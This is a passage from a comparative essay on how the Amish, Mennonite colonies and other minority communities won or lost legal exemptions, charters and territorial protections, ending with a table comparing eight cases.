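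Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that 38 other coastal Indigenous communities in Panama might have to move. If each move cost as much as the first, the total would be about $570 million.

The 1925 agreement dealt with police and rebels, and the later laws dealt mainly with land and authority. None of them covered sea-level rise, which Panama did little to cause and no guarantor could stop. But because the Guna had won territory on the mainland as well as the islands, the families of Gardi Sugdub could move without leaving Guna land.

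## The Amish and legal exemptions in the United States

Unlike the Guna, who won a territory with its own assembly, the Amish have no territory. They buy farms and houses on the open market, live among other Americans and rely on exemptions from legal duties that apply to their neighbours. They are Anabaptists, Christians who baptise only people old enough to choose baptism. The Amish split from other Anabaptists in Switzerland and Alsace in 1693 and began settling in Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. By June 2026, about 421,200 lived in 33 US states and three Canadian provinces, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*.

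### How a congregation decides

An Amish congregation usually has 20 to 40 households. Its rules, the Ordnung, cover clothing, work and machines. Members review them twice a year before communion. No higher authority sets rules for all Amish, so one congregation may allow a device that another a few miles away forbids.

Often a few Amish church members start using a device, usually for work, before there is any rule about it. Ministers and neighbours watch how it affects family life, and the congregation then accepts it, restricts it or tells members to give it up. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, some Amish families put telephones in their homes in the early 1900s, and the church banned home telephones around 1910. It later tolerated shared telephones in sheds outside, where people could call a doctor or a customer but were less likely to gossip.

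Pauling and Phillips, drawing on the sociologist Donald Kraybill, describe such compromises as bargaining with modernity. Many of them let the Amish use a thing without owning it. An Amish man may pay a neighbour to drive him to work, but he may not own a car. A car at home would let each member of the family go off alone at any time, whereas a hired ride takes planning and costs money. Kevin Kelly, who runs the website The Technium, saw a constant stream of minivans full of Amish men pass a school that the children had reached by scooter.

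### Smartphones, plain computers and AI

*How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* draws on three years of research that Ems began in Indiana in 2012. One settlement sent out about 100 construction crews a day, and they needed to make calls from the road. Ministers feared that mobile phones would bring pornography and make affairs easier to hide. The settlement compromised on the "black-box phone", a landline handset connected to a cellular unit that runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry and cannot send texts, and the whole crew can hear every call.

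Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite in Lancaster County, has sold a "plain computer" since 2004. It handles documents, accounts and technical drawings but has no internet, music or games. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), Hoover guesses he sells 400 a year and admits he never asked the church for permission. Some communities banned the machine. Others wanted more programs than he would allow, so they built their own versions and eventually began using the internet.

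Practice is often looser than the rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it, and she sees this as freedom to adapt rather than hypocrisy. Her view may be generous, since she relied on interviews with about thirty Amish "thought leaders". According to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*, mobile phones spread through some settlements "under the radar" and were accepted by default once most members had them. Hoover expects a big split among Lancaster County's Amish over smartphones.

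Researchers disagree about how this will affect the Amish. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* reports that Ems thinks they are doing fine, but that Jantzi suggested social media would eventually undermine their values.

AI tools have reached the Amish mainly through business. Lewis Wengerd of Holmes County, Ohio, needed to research an excavating machine for his employer, but his church bans smartphones. He used his flip phone to call a telephone version of ChatGPT, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. In Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) reports that another relative, the minister Daniel Wengerd, helped his congregation decide to ban smartphones and social media but allow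 flip phones, e-bikes and filtered internet access.

Few Amish people use AI so far. The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online, and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is under 2,000 people. Those who do use it mostly use it at work. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old chicken salesman, said he couldn't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because at home he had horses to ride and chickens to feed.

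### Population growth and the move away from farming

The Amish population grew by about 10,245, or 2.5 percent, in the year to June 2026. Elizabethtown College gives a doubling time of about 20 years. The population would double in 22 years at the growth rate since 2017 and in 28 years at the latest year's rate, though a single year's estimate is rough. Amish families founded 43 new settlements in North America that year, and no existing settlement dissolved.

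Almost all this growth comes from births. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of young people join the church. If a couple has five children and 85 percent of them stay, more than four new members replace the two parents. If only half stayed, an average of two and a half would replace them, and the population would still grow. Growth alone therefore doesn't show that most young people want to remain.

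Large families have also made it harder to make a living from farming. Peaceful Societies (2017) describes young people around Lancaster County who cannot find land to buy, so they move to less populated regions, take jobs or open businesses. In the largest settlements, most men now work in trades such as construction, furniture-making and manufacturing. Michigan Public (2013) links this change to faster adoption of technology, because technology solves problems that businesses have and farms do not. Working in trades also brings the Amish into more contact with tax and labour law, and their main legal protections date from when most of them farmed.

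### Schooling and *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

Amish children went to rural public schools with little trouble until states merged those schools into larger ones and required teenagers to stay in school longer. Many Amish communities then opened one-room schools that ended at eighth grade, when pupils are about 14. In 1965 officials in Buchanan County, Iowa, tried to bus Amish children to a public school, and newspapers printed a photograph of the children running into a cornfield. Two years later Iowa's legislature allowed exemptions.

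In Wisconsin, three fathers refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to high school, although state law required attendance until 16. A court fined each father five dollars. The Amish generally avoid lawsuits, but a committee of sympathetic outsiders, led by the Lutheran minister William Lindholm, found them a lawyer and paid for the case.

The US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that high school would expose teenagers to worldly values just when they should be preparing for Amish adulthood, and that this threatened the survival of their religious community. He thought the state had little to gain from one or two more years of schooling, since the Amish trained their children for work and supported themselves. He added that probably few other religious groups could make such a case.

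### Social Security and military service

Congress required self-employed farmers to pay into Social Security, the federal pension scheme, starting in 1955. Many Amish refused to pay because they believe the church should look after its own members. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, and sold them to cover his debt. The seizure won the Amish widespread sympathy.

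In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of some religious groups from Social Security taxes. The groups had to oppose insurance, have existed since at least 1950 and care for their own dependants. Members who claim the exemption give up Social Security and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. The government loses their contributions but avoids paying their pensions and medical bills. People who leave the church in middle age may not have enough working years left to earn a full pension.

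Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, employed other Amish men and did not pay Social Security tax for them. In *United States v. Lee* (1982) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the tax system could not work if every believer could opt out, and that people who choose to go into business must follow the rules that bind their competitors. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but noted that exempting Amish workers would probably save the government money. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption from Social Security tax to Amish employees of Amish employers, but those who work for outsiders still pay it.

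The Amish also refuse to fight. During the First World War the army drafted Amish men, and some who refused to wear a uniform were beaten or imprisoned. From 1940 conscientious objectors could do civilian work instead. In the 1950s and 1960s this often meant two years of work in a city hospital, and some young men did not return to Amish life. A national Amish committee, formed in 1966, persuaded the government to let men serve on farms. The draft ended in 1973, so no one has tested this exemption since.

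### Disputes over septic systems and buggies

More recent disputes concern health and safety rules and often involve the Swartzentruber Amish, one of the strictest branches. Fillmore County, Minnesota, adopted a rule in 2013 requiring septic systems for water from sinks and laundry. Swartzentruber families offered to filter this water through basins of wood chips instead. The county refused and asked a court to order them out of their homes if they did not comply.

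In *Mast v. Fillmore County* (2021), the US Supreme Court told the state courts to reconsider the case. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the county had to justify refusing an exemption to these particular families, and noted that Minnesota let campers and cabin owners empty gray water onto the ground. A state appeals court ruled for the families in 2023. But in a similar dispute in Pennsylvania, a divided court made an Old Order family connect to the town sewer through an electric pump, according to ABA Journal's *Amish family ordered by state appellate court to use electric sewer pump*.

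Many Amish people put lights on their buggies. News From The States describes solar panels on buggy roofs that power flashing red lights. The Swartzentruber Amish reject such lights and also the orange triangle that marks slow vehicles, though a buggy that drivers can't see endangers other people as well as the family inside it. In 1990 Minnesota's highest court let them use reflective tape and a lantern instead of the triangle. Kentucky jailed several men who refused to pay fines over the triangle, then changed its law in 2012 to allow tape. But since 2022 Ohio has required a flashing yellow light, which has led to new fines.

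### New York's school vaccination rule

New York let parents refuse school vaccines on religious grounds from 1966 until 2019, when it ended the exemption after a large measles outbreak. *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines* (Curtis, 2026) reports that the outbreak spread in Orthodox Jewish communities. The share of private and parochial school students with religious exemptions had also risen, from 0.54 to 1.53 percent. The Amish lost their exemption largely because of events in other communities.

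New York State fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 in 2022 for admitting unvaccinated children. The law allows a fine of up to $2,000 per child per day, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Miller v. McDonald* (2026). The largest fine, $52,000, was the maximum for 26 children on a single day. At that rate, a fine covering a 180-day school year would have exceeded $9 million. The schools say even the existing fines threaten to close them.

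The schools sued, and the appeals court ruled against them in March 2025, finding that the law's threat to their religion was "not equivalent to the existential threat" in *Yoder*, according to Education Week (2025). That December the Supreme Court set the decision aside and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), which had let parents withdraw young children from lessons with storybooks they objected to on religious grounds. *Mahmoud* also made clear that *Yoder* protects other parents as well as the Amish, so the state must have an exceptionally strong reason for any law that burdens a child's religious upbringing as the law in *Yoder* did.

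On 30 June 2026 the appeals court ruled against the schools again. The Amish argued that a vaccine is a heavier burden than a lesson, because parents can answer a lesson at home but cannot undo an injection. The judges replied that the burden must be of the same kind as the lesson's, however heavy it is, and that a vaccination rule does not teach children anything contrary to their faith. They also rejected the argument that isolated Amish communities pose little risk. Almost no children in these schools were vaccinated, and diseases including measles and polio had recently spread in some Amish communities.

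The schools asked the Supreme Court in October to take the case again. *Amish threaten mass exodus from New York over vaccine fight* (Moore, 2026) reports that the Amish may leave the state, as Mennonites have left countries that withdrew their privileges. On 3 December the Court refused an emergency request from a Maine father who wanted a religious exemption for his son, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026). Only two justices noted that they would have granted it. The order does not settle the Amish case, but it is a poor sign for the schools.

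### Why governments have accommodated the Amish

The exemptions that have lasted place little burden on outsiders. Amish teenagers who leave school at 14 bear most of the consequences themselves, and members who pay no Social Security tax draw no pension. Vaccination is different because infections can spread to other people. This pattern fits the major disputes but not all of them, since some states have accepted poorly marked buggies.

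Exempting the Amish places little burden on the country, partly because they make up only a little over 0.1 percent of the US population, too few to affect the army or the pension system. At last year's growth rate, there would be about 5 million Amish in a hundred years, and exempting them might become a significant burden.

The Amish are also useful to their neighbours. They pay income and property taxes, including for public schools that most of them do not use, and their businesses sell to outsiders. Millions of tourists visit Lancaster County each year, many of them to see Amish life. Tourism gives local businesses a reason to want the Amish to stay, and it adds to a wider public affection for them that their lawyers know how to use. One of those lawyers, Hiram Sasser, told Moore that the Amish belong on a list of Americana with apple pie and fireworks.

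Shared religion has probably made this affection easier. American judges and legislators could recognise the Amish as devout Christians, even if they found their rules odd. Shared language explains less, because the Amish learn English but speak a German dialect at home and in church. Yet the government never put Amish children through anything like its boarding schools for Native Americans, and race surely had much to do with this.

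Amish votes matter less than politicians hope. WHYY's *Republicans seek votes among the Amish, who rarely cast them* explains that most Amish people do not vote because they see themselves as citizens of a heavenly kingdom. Despite speculation that they could swing Pennsylvania in 2024, fewer Amish people voted in Lancaster County that year than in 2020, according to WHP 580's *Measuring the Amish Vote in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, 2024* (2026).

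Outside lawyers have been essential in court because the Amish are reluctant to sue, but these lawyers often have aims of their own. Those in the New York case include First Liberty Institute, which campaigns for religious freedom, and Siri & Glimstad, known for challenging vaccine requirements. Either might want a broad ruling when the schools would be content with a local compromise. The exemptions' small burden on others and public sympathy for the Amish seem to have mattered most, and the lawyers turned that sympathy into enforceable rights.

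### Children's freedom to choose

The main objection to this arrangement is that it protects the community's autonomy by limiting its children's. Justice William O. Douglas raised it in his partial dissent in *Yoder*. One of the three teenagers, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religious beliefs were against going to high school, so Douglas agreed that her father should win, but nobody had asked the other two about their views. Douglas wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and that parents who end that child's schooling early may permanently rule out those careers. He wanted the courts to hear from the children before exempting their parents.

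In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg took the argument further, saying that children have a "right to an open future", which adults must protect until the children can choose for themselves. Torah Bontrager, who left the Amish at 15, founded an organisation that campaigns to overturn *Yoder*. People who leave often have no high school diploma and few friends outside the community. If they leave after baptism, their church may shun them, and relatives may then refuse to eat or do business with them. CBS News' *How Lovina Zook left the Amish and found an online audience* (2026) profiles an unusually successful leaver, a 23-year-old who grew up without using a phone or computer and now has six million followers.

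Isolation can also hide abuse. Children in Amish schools may have no regular contact with a teacher or doctor from outside, and churches have sometimes dealt with offenders through confession and a few weeks of shunning, after which they expect victims to forgive. In 2020 the journalist Sarah McClure found 52 official cases of child sexual assault among the Amish in seven states over two decades. Her count doesn't establish whether abuse is more common among the Amish than elsewhere, but several victims told her that their communities had discouraged them from going to the police. Some people in these communities acknowledge the problem, including Hoover, the computer maker, who co-wrote a book on how the communities respond to abuse in the family.

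Burger replied to Douglas that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents for their own conduct, and that nothing in the case suggested they were keeping their children out of school against the children's wishes. If the state could overrule parents whenever a child might want something else, he argued, it could interfere in any religious upbringing. Justice Byron White accepted that some Amish children might want to be physicists or ballet dancers, but thought eight years of schooling left them able to catch up. He would have viewed the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling.

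Defenders also point out that the Amish do not baptise children. Young people decide whether to be baptised in their late teens or early twenties, many after a period of looser rules, and those who leave before baptism usually avoid formal shunning. They may have learned a trade that can support them outside. *Yoder* does not exempt anyone from the criminal law, so the police can investigate abuse in an Amish home as they would anywhere else, though in practice someone has to report it first.

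The high retention rate may show that young people value Amish life, or that they have little chance of making another life. In Holmes County, the strictest churches have kept more of their young people than the most permissive ones, which could mean that strictness builds commitment or that it makes leaving harder. In northern Indiana in the early 1990s, the sociologist Thomas Meyers found that people who had attended public school were more likely to leave than those who had attended Amish schools. Public schooling may have widened their choices, as Douglas would have expected, but less traditional families may also have been more willing to use public schools.

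Neither study can show what the same people would have chosen with more education, let alone whether an enclave could keep its young people from leaving for a world run by AI. A state could also make leaving easier without requiring every teenager to attend high school, by offering free schooling and housing to adults who leave and sending social workers to Amish schools. Such help would do less for a 14-year-old who wants to stay in school now, which was the situation Douglas had in mind.

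## Mennonite charters and the right to leave

Conservative Mennonites have several times left a country after its government withdrew a promise to them. Mennonites, like the Amish, are Anabaptists. They take their name from Menno Simons, a sixteenth-century Dutch leader, and traditionally refuse to fight or swear oaths. Rulers who wanted good farmers gave them charters of special rights, each of which Mennonites called a *Privilegium*. One Low German-speaking branch moved from the Low Countries to the area around Danzig (now Gdańsk, Poland), and from there to Russia, Canada and Latin America.

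### Russia's invitation and the charter of 1800

In 1763 Catherine the Great invited foreigners to settle what she called uncultivated parts of the Russian Empire. Her terms, translated in German History Intersections' *Manifesto Issued by Empress Catherine II of Russia (July 22, 1763)*, included travel money, interest-free loans and up to thirty years without taxes. Villages could run their internal affairs, and neither the settlers nor their descendants would have to serve in the army. Settlers could also leave Russia if they paid the treasury a share of what they had gained there, which was a fifth if they left within five years and a tenth if they left later.

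Mennonites began arriving in Russia in 1789 from the Danzig area, where Prussia had restricted their right to buy land. Russia recruited them quietly to avoid being caught luring away other rulers' subjects, according to a history held by the Mennonite Heritage Archives.

Two Mennonite ministers then spent two years in St Petersburg petitioning for a charter of their own, and Tsar Paul signed it in 1800. It gave each family about 71 hectares and promised that the army would never take Mennonites or their descendants against their will. In return, the government expected them to be a model for other settlers. Mennonites later remembered the charter as protecting their way of life, including their schools, "for all time". But Urry points out in *A History of the Mennonites' Russian Privilegium* that it does not mention education.

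Mennonites had learned in Prussia that a new ruler might not honour a predecessor's promise, so they repeatedly asked later tsars to confirm the charter. Officials usually replied that there was no need. In 1838 the government assured them that they could use the charter "now, and in the future, as before". But officials had already warned Johann Cornies, a Mennonite reformer, that laws could change and that his people might lose their privileges if they did not work hard.

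Prussian Mennonites who settled near the Volga in the 1850s were exempt from military service for only twenty years, after which they had to pay 300 silver rubles for each man excused, according to Klippenstein's *Broken Promises or National Progress*. The government probably promised less because it needed new settlers less than it had in 1800.

### How Russia withdrew the exemption

Defeat in the Crimean War convinced Tsar Alexander II's ministers that Russia needed a modern army. In November 1870 they announced plans to conscript men of every class, including the nobles and merchants who had usually avoided service. Reformers argued that special privileges had suited a pioneering period that was over. They also wanted Mennonite schools to teach in Russian under state supervision.

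Prussia had already ended its own Mennonites' exemption from military service in 1867, and in March 1868 the king allowed them to serve as non-combatants, which satisfied most of them, according to Anabaptist Historians' *Mennonites Accept and Contest Military Service in the German East* (2018).

In 1872 Canada sent an agent, William Hespeler, to recruit Mennonites in southern Russia. The Russian police pressured him to leave, although Russia had once recruited Mennonite settlers by similar methods. By early 1874 whole congregations were preparing to emigrate, and the tsar sent General Eduard von Todleben to offer a compromise. Young Mennonites could work in forests, workshops or fire brigades instead of joining the army. They would live in separate units with their own pastors, and Mennonite communities would pay most of the cost.

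About two-thirds of Russia's Mennonites stayed on these terms. Klippenstein estimates that more than 17,000 left, many of them selling their property for very little. The threat of a mass departure had led the government to improve its offer, which helped those who stayed.

Taylor Hansen (2005) notes in *Las migraciones menonitas al norte de México entre 1922 y 1940* that about 10,000 of the emigrants went to the United States, which had refused to negotiate a charter with them. Only about 7,000 went to Canada, which had offered one, so most of the emigrants were evidently willing to move without a written promise.

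### Canada's promise and Manitoba's school laws

Canada wanted farmers for Manitoba, a province it had created in 1870. In July 1873 the secretary of its agriculture department set out fifteen terms in the *Letter from John Lowe to the Mennonite Delegates from Russia to Manitoba*. Lowe promised Mennonites complete exemption from military service, cheap passage from Hamburg and exclusive use of eight townships. Each settler aged 21 or over could have 160 acres free and buy another 480 at a dollar an acre. He also promised, in clause 10, that they could practise their religion and educate their children "without any kind of molestation or restriction whatever".

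The promise about education was weaker than it looked. Canada's constitution gave the provinces power over schools, so Lowe had promised something his government did not control. Within days, the cabinet order that gave the agreement legal force added the words "as provided by law". Epp, in *Mennonites in Canada, 1786-1920*, found no evidence that anyone told the Mennonites about either problem, though he thinks clerks may have made the change innocently.

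Manitoba first tried to persuade Mennonites to accept public schools. A compromise in 1897 allowed some teaching in German, and attendance was still voluntary. Heinrich Ewert, a Mennonite and a school inspector for the province, helped raise the number of public schools in Mennonite districts from eight in 1891 to 42 in 1902, about a third of the total. In 1907 the government ordered schools to fly the British flag every day, and eleven of them became private again. At Altbergthal, parents hired their own teacher, while the government's teacher raised the flag on 202 school days with no pupils attending.

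The First World War made German-speaking pacifists deeply unpopular. In 1916 Manitoba made English the only language of instruction in public schools and required children aged 7 to 14 to attend them unless they had a satisfactory private education. Saskatchewan passed similar laws in 1917, and officials there had brought 50 prosecutions by 1918, according to the Mennonite Heritage Archives' *Neu Kronsthal* (2016). Some parents in the two provinces lost property or went to jail. Mennonites appealed as far as the Privy Council in London, without success.

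The exemption from military service held up better. Taylor Hansen writes that the courts tried men who refused to join the army in 1917 but released them.

Mennonites disagreed about schools. The Old Colony, the strictest large group, demanded a freedom over education from the government that it did not give its own members. Its bishop in Saskatchewan, Jacob Wiens, excommunicated families who left the church's private school for a public one. Jacob Friesen, a merchant, complained to the provincial government in 1908 that he had lost his home and business because church members could no longer deal with him. Another excommunicated man sued for $1,000 and won.

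### The charters of 1921

Conservative leaders decided to look for another country. Their delegates made eight trips between August 1919 and August 1921, according to the Plett Foundation. Quiring (1934) reports that Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina all refused to give them control of their schools and exemption from military service. Taylor Hansen explains that Argentina was already attracting many immigrants without granting special rights, so it had little reason to offer any.

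Mexico and Paraguay had more to gain. After a decade of revolution, President Álvaro Obregón of Mexico wanted to revive farming and strengthen the state's hold on the north. In February 1921 he promised Mennonites their own schools and exemption from oaths and military service. Paraguay passed a law with similar guarantees that July. It wanted farmers in the Chaco, a hot, thinly populated region that Bolivia also claimed.

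Over the next decade, between 5,000 and 8,000 Mennonites moved from Canada to Mexico and about 1,800 to Paraguay, according to *Mennonites and Canadian Accommodation*, from the Canadian Museum of Immigration at Pier 21. Some newspapers had predicted that 200,000 might leave, but the communities involved had only about 40,000 members, of whom roughly a sixth to a quarter left.

The land in Paraguay was not ready when the settlers arrived, so they waited in a river port, where typhoid and other diseases killed more than 200 people. More than 300 others returned to Canada, according to the Mennonite Heritage Village. On these figures, about one emigrant in nine died and one in six went back. Those who continued travelled for three weeks, mostly by oxcart, according to Faith Today's *Canadian Mennonites in Latin America* (2017).

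Mexico's promise had a legal weakness too, because the 1917 constitution barred religious bodies from running primary schools. Presidents Plutarco Elías Calles and Lázaro Cárdenas tried to annul the charter, but the colonies continued. In 1955 the government threatened to bring the Mennonites into its social security system. Officials in Belize, then a British colony, knew of their discontent and invited them to send a delegation. Mennonites founded the first colonies there in 1958. Others went to Bolivia, whose president wanted foreign farmers for the eastern lowlands, and founded four colonies on more than 50,000 hectares in 1967 and 1968. Bolivia now has about a hundred colonies, more than any other country in Latin America.

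### Those who stayed in Russia after 1917

The Mennonites who accepted Todleben's compromise did well for another forty years. By 1914 they had 400 elementary schools and 13 high schools. During the First World War, however, the government planned to confiscate land from people of "enemy descent". In 1916 a provincial governor made the Mennonites surrender their original copy of the 1800 charter, apparently believing that this would cancel it. Officials returned it in 1917 after realising that its terms were also in the published laws.

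In 1919, during the civil war, anarchist forces occupied the colony that kept the charter. One of their commanders gave the Mennonite secretary a receipt and took the document away wrapped in an old sack. Nobody is known to have seen it since. By then the charter could not have protected the colonies. Armed bands killed hundreds of Mennonites, and some young men formed a self-defence unit, even though this went against their church's principles.

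About 21,000 Mennonites left for North America in the 1920s. Most went to Canada, which had barred Mennonite immigrants from 1919 to 1922. Epp records that in 1919 one member of parliament said he wanted no "Hutterites, or any other kind of 'ites'". By 1929 the Soviet Union had closed its borders. It forced the remaining Mennonites onto collective farms, closed their churches and sent many people to labour camps. In 1941 it began deporting them, along with other ethnic Germans, to Siberia and Central Asia. The families who stayed in 1874 had made a reasonable choice, but most of them could no longer leave when conditions became far worse.

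### Old Colony life today

Many Mennonites now live much like their neighbours, but the strictest Old Colony communities reject cars, telephones and mains electricity. Their tractors have steel wheels because rubber tyres would make it easy to drive to town. The total number of Mennonites is uncertain. The Mennonite World Conference counts 2.13 million members of churches in the wider Anabaptist tradition, but this count leaves out many Old Colony Mennonites, according to Christianity Today (2024).

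Disagreements over technology often split colonies. When a majority accepts rubber tyres or pickup trucks, stricter families may move away and start again. Large families also run out of farmland. *Colombia and Peru* (Giesbrecht, 2024) reports that Low German Mennonites have founded more than 100 new colonies in Latin America since 2000. Most of these moves did not follow a broken promise, so the charters explain only part of Mennonite migration.

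Moving as a group is easier than leaving alone. Colony schools teach in German, and many women speak only Low German, which makes it hard to find work or report a crime outside the colony. A charter can protect a colony from the state without protecting its members from one another. In 2011 a Bolivian court convicted seven men from one Old Colony community of drugging and raping more than a hundred women and girls over several years.

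### Why governments kept and broke their promises

Russia's exemption lasted 74 years, from the charter to the conscription law, and Canada's promise on schools lasted 43. Both governments made their promises when they needed farmers in regions they had only recently brought under control. They withdrew the promises once they had stronger administrations and wanted their citizens to speak a common language and accept the same duties. This fits the commitment problem, because a government that already has its farms and towns has less to lose by offending the people who built them.

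The settlers sped up this change themselves by building roads and showing that remote land could be farmed profitably. In 1975 Mennonites from Belize founded a colony in Bolivia, 250 kilometres from the nearest developed farmland. In the 2000s other farmers began to cultivate the land around it.

War seems to have played a part alongside state growth. Taylor Hansen thinks that most Mennonites in Manitoba, even in the Old Colony, would probably have accepted bilingual schools without the war. Russia's reforms also followed a military defeat. Without these shocks, both promises might have faded through compromise, and far fewer people might have left.

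Emigration worked because governments competed for settlers. Mennonites could not punish Russia or Canada, but they could take their skills to a government that still needed them. People might lack that option in a world dominated by AI. Mennonites had less bargaining power after the First World War, when several countries turned them down before two accepted. They also needed money for land and travel, and a government willing to let them go. In both Russia and Canada, most Mennonites stayed and adapted.

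### Land that other people were using

The frontiers that governments offered Mennonites were seldom empty. Russian armies had driven the Ottomans from the region north of the Black Sea, and most of its Muslim population had fled. Canada had obtained the land in southern Manitoba through an 1871 treaty with the Anishinaabe and Cree, only two years before Lowe wrote his letter.

The Mennonites who settled in the Chaco had sought protection from powerful governments, but they became powerful neighbours to the Enlhet, an Indigenous people. The settlers bought land from a private company while the Enlhet were still living on it, and many Enlhet later worked on Mennonite farms. Mennonite colonies now control about 1.8 million hectares in Paraguay, or 4.5 percent of the country, although Mennonites make up less than half a percent of its population.

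The colonies have had a substantial environmental impact despite refusing modern conveniences. By 2020 they covered about 3.9 million hectares in Latin America, more than the land area of the Netherlands. Colonists have turned dry forest in Bolivia and Paraguay into soybean fields and pasture, and since 2017 they have cleared rainforest in Peru, where prosecutors have investigated them for doing so without permits. The colonists generally reply that they bought the land and need it to feed their families. Governments share responsibility because several invited Mennonites specifically to farm uncultivated land.

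Settlers who seek isolation can also move closer to people who want it even more. In the northern Chaco, some Ayoreo still avoid all contact with outsiders. Ranchers, including some Mennonites, have been clearing the forest where these Ayoreo live to raise cattle.

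## What made protections hold or fail across the cases

The eight cases differ in how much outsiders wanted the land, how hard it was to reach and what the stronger side stood to lose by breaking its promise. The table compares them on these points and on the four measures of autonomy, with the Sentinelese representing the Andaman Islands and the Lakota representing the United States. In counting years, protection starts with the 1957 reserve for the Sentinelese, the 1987 policy for isolated peoples in Brazil, the 1992 decree for the Yanomami, *Wisconsin v. Yoder* for the Amish, and the first agreement, charter or reserve for the others.

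| | Sentinelese | Isolated peoples in Brazil | Yanomami | Isolated peoples in Ecuador and Peru | Lakota | Guna | Amish | Mennonites in Russia and Manitoba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of land to outsiders** | Low | Varies; timber, pasture | High; gold | High; oil, timber | High from 1874; gold | Moderate, then lower | High; farmland | Low, then rising |
| **Remoteness** | Island with a reef | Forest, some near roads | Forest, mostly roadless | Forest, with new roads | Remote until the 1870s | Islands and forested coast | None | Remote at first |
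| **Who enforces** | Coast Guard, police, islanders | FUNAI | Police, armed forces, FUNAI | Governments, Indigenous neighbours | US Army | Guna Congress, Panama | Courts | The governments that made the promises |
| **Outside guarantor** | None | None | None | Inter-American Court, with weak powers | None | United States in 1925 | None | None |
| **Cost it can impose** | Arrows against small landings | Very little | Bad publicity | Arrows; neighbours' lawsuits | War, until 1877 | Revolt, later votes | Lawsuits | Emigration |
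| **Usefulness to protector** | None | None | Little | None | Little | Votes | Trade, taxes, tourism | Frontier farming |
| **A place to go** | No | Deeper forest, for some | Little | Deeper forest, for some | No | Mainland, cities | Other states | Other countries |
| **Years of protection** | 69 so far | 39 so far | 34 so far | 27 and 24 so far | Under 9 | 101 so far | 54 so far | 74 and 43 |
| **Survival** | Yes, number unknown | Some growing, some gone | Yes, after many deaths | Yes, after killings | Yes | Yes | Growing fast | Yes, with heavy losses in Russia after 1917 |
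| **Territory** | All kept | Uneven | Boundary kept, land invaded | Partly protected | Mostly lost | Mostly kept | Private farms only | Emigrants gave it up |
| **Self-rule** | Full | Full where outsiders stay away | Strong | Full where outsiders stay away | Limited | Strong | Within the church | Lost control of schools |
| **Freedom to leave** | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a personal cost | Yes, at a personal cost |

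Many of these entries are rough judgements. The durations are also hard to compare because six of the eight protections are still in force. A long-lived promise can also protect poorly. The Yanomami decree remained law while miners overran the territory.

### Does protection last only on unwanted land?

Brazil's history suggests that strong societies leave weaker ones alone only where they don't want the land. In *Índios do Brasil*, the anthropologist Julio Cezar Melatti observes that most Indigenous societies disappeared wherever settlers advanced. Most of the remaining ones are surrounded by settlers or live in places that settlers have only recently reached. Colonists took coastal land for sugar cane in the sixteenth century, and later moved inland for cattle pasture, gold and rubber. Land that outsiders didn't want in one century could be worth invading in the next, as the Shompen of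 Great Nicobar have found.

The Jarawa case shows that protection can fail even when outsiders want nothing in the land itself. The Jarawa have the same legal protection as the Sentinelese, and both peoples spent decades driving outsiders away with arrows. But the Jarawa reserve lies between Port Blair and the settlements to the north, so the government ran a road through it. The sea also keeps settlers away from the Sentinelese, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in outcomes is due to the road.

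The Yanomami territory offers a clearer comparison, because the people, the boundary and the forest stayed the same while enforcement changed. Mining spread fastest while the price of gold was flat and almost disappeared while it was rising, so the value of the land cannot fully explain how much mining took place. The government also restored health care and changed its public position on mining after 2022, so patrols may not be the only cause of the decline. They are still the most likely reason that miners left when gold was most profitable.

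The Amish also live on land that other people want. They keep it because they own it under the same property law as everyone else, and their neighbours could not easily weaken that law without putting their own farms at risk.

Protection can therefore hold on valuable land, but only if somebody keeps paying for it or has their own reasons to respect the owner's title. Low land value helps mainly because the protector gives up little by keeping its promise. The Yanomami recovery is less than four years old, whereas North Sentinel has been closed to settlers for almost seventy years.

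### Restraining the protector and keeping out intruders

A safeguard that restrains either the protector or intruders may not restrain the other. Melatti notes that the Brazilian state stopped permitting war against Indigenous peoples after independence, but settlers defied the ban and kept fighting them.

Distance, water and arrows keep out many intruders, and patrols can keep out more by cutting off intruders' supplies. Indigenous neighbours also provide much of the protection. In the Arariboia territory in Maranhão, a group of Guajajara patrol the forest they share with isolated Awá. They have closed 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads that existed when they began, according to Survival International, but loggers and others have killed six of the group. Further west, the Kinja have built a guard post to protect the isolated Pirititi. In the Javari Valley, some Kanamari, Matsés and Marubo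 communities have moved their villages to give isolated groups more room. Such neighbours know the forest well and have a lasting interest in protecting it, but they could not stop a government that decided to build a dam there.

A government is more likely to keep a promise if breaking it would harm its own interests. The Lakota and the Guna both fought their governments to a settlement, but the Lakota's lasted less than nine years and the Guna's has lasted 101. The Guna faced a much weaker state, had an American diplomat as mediator and lived on land that became less valuable to outsiders soon afterwards. Any of these differences might explain why their settlement has lasted longer.

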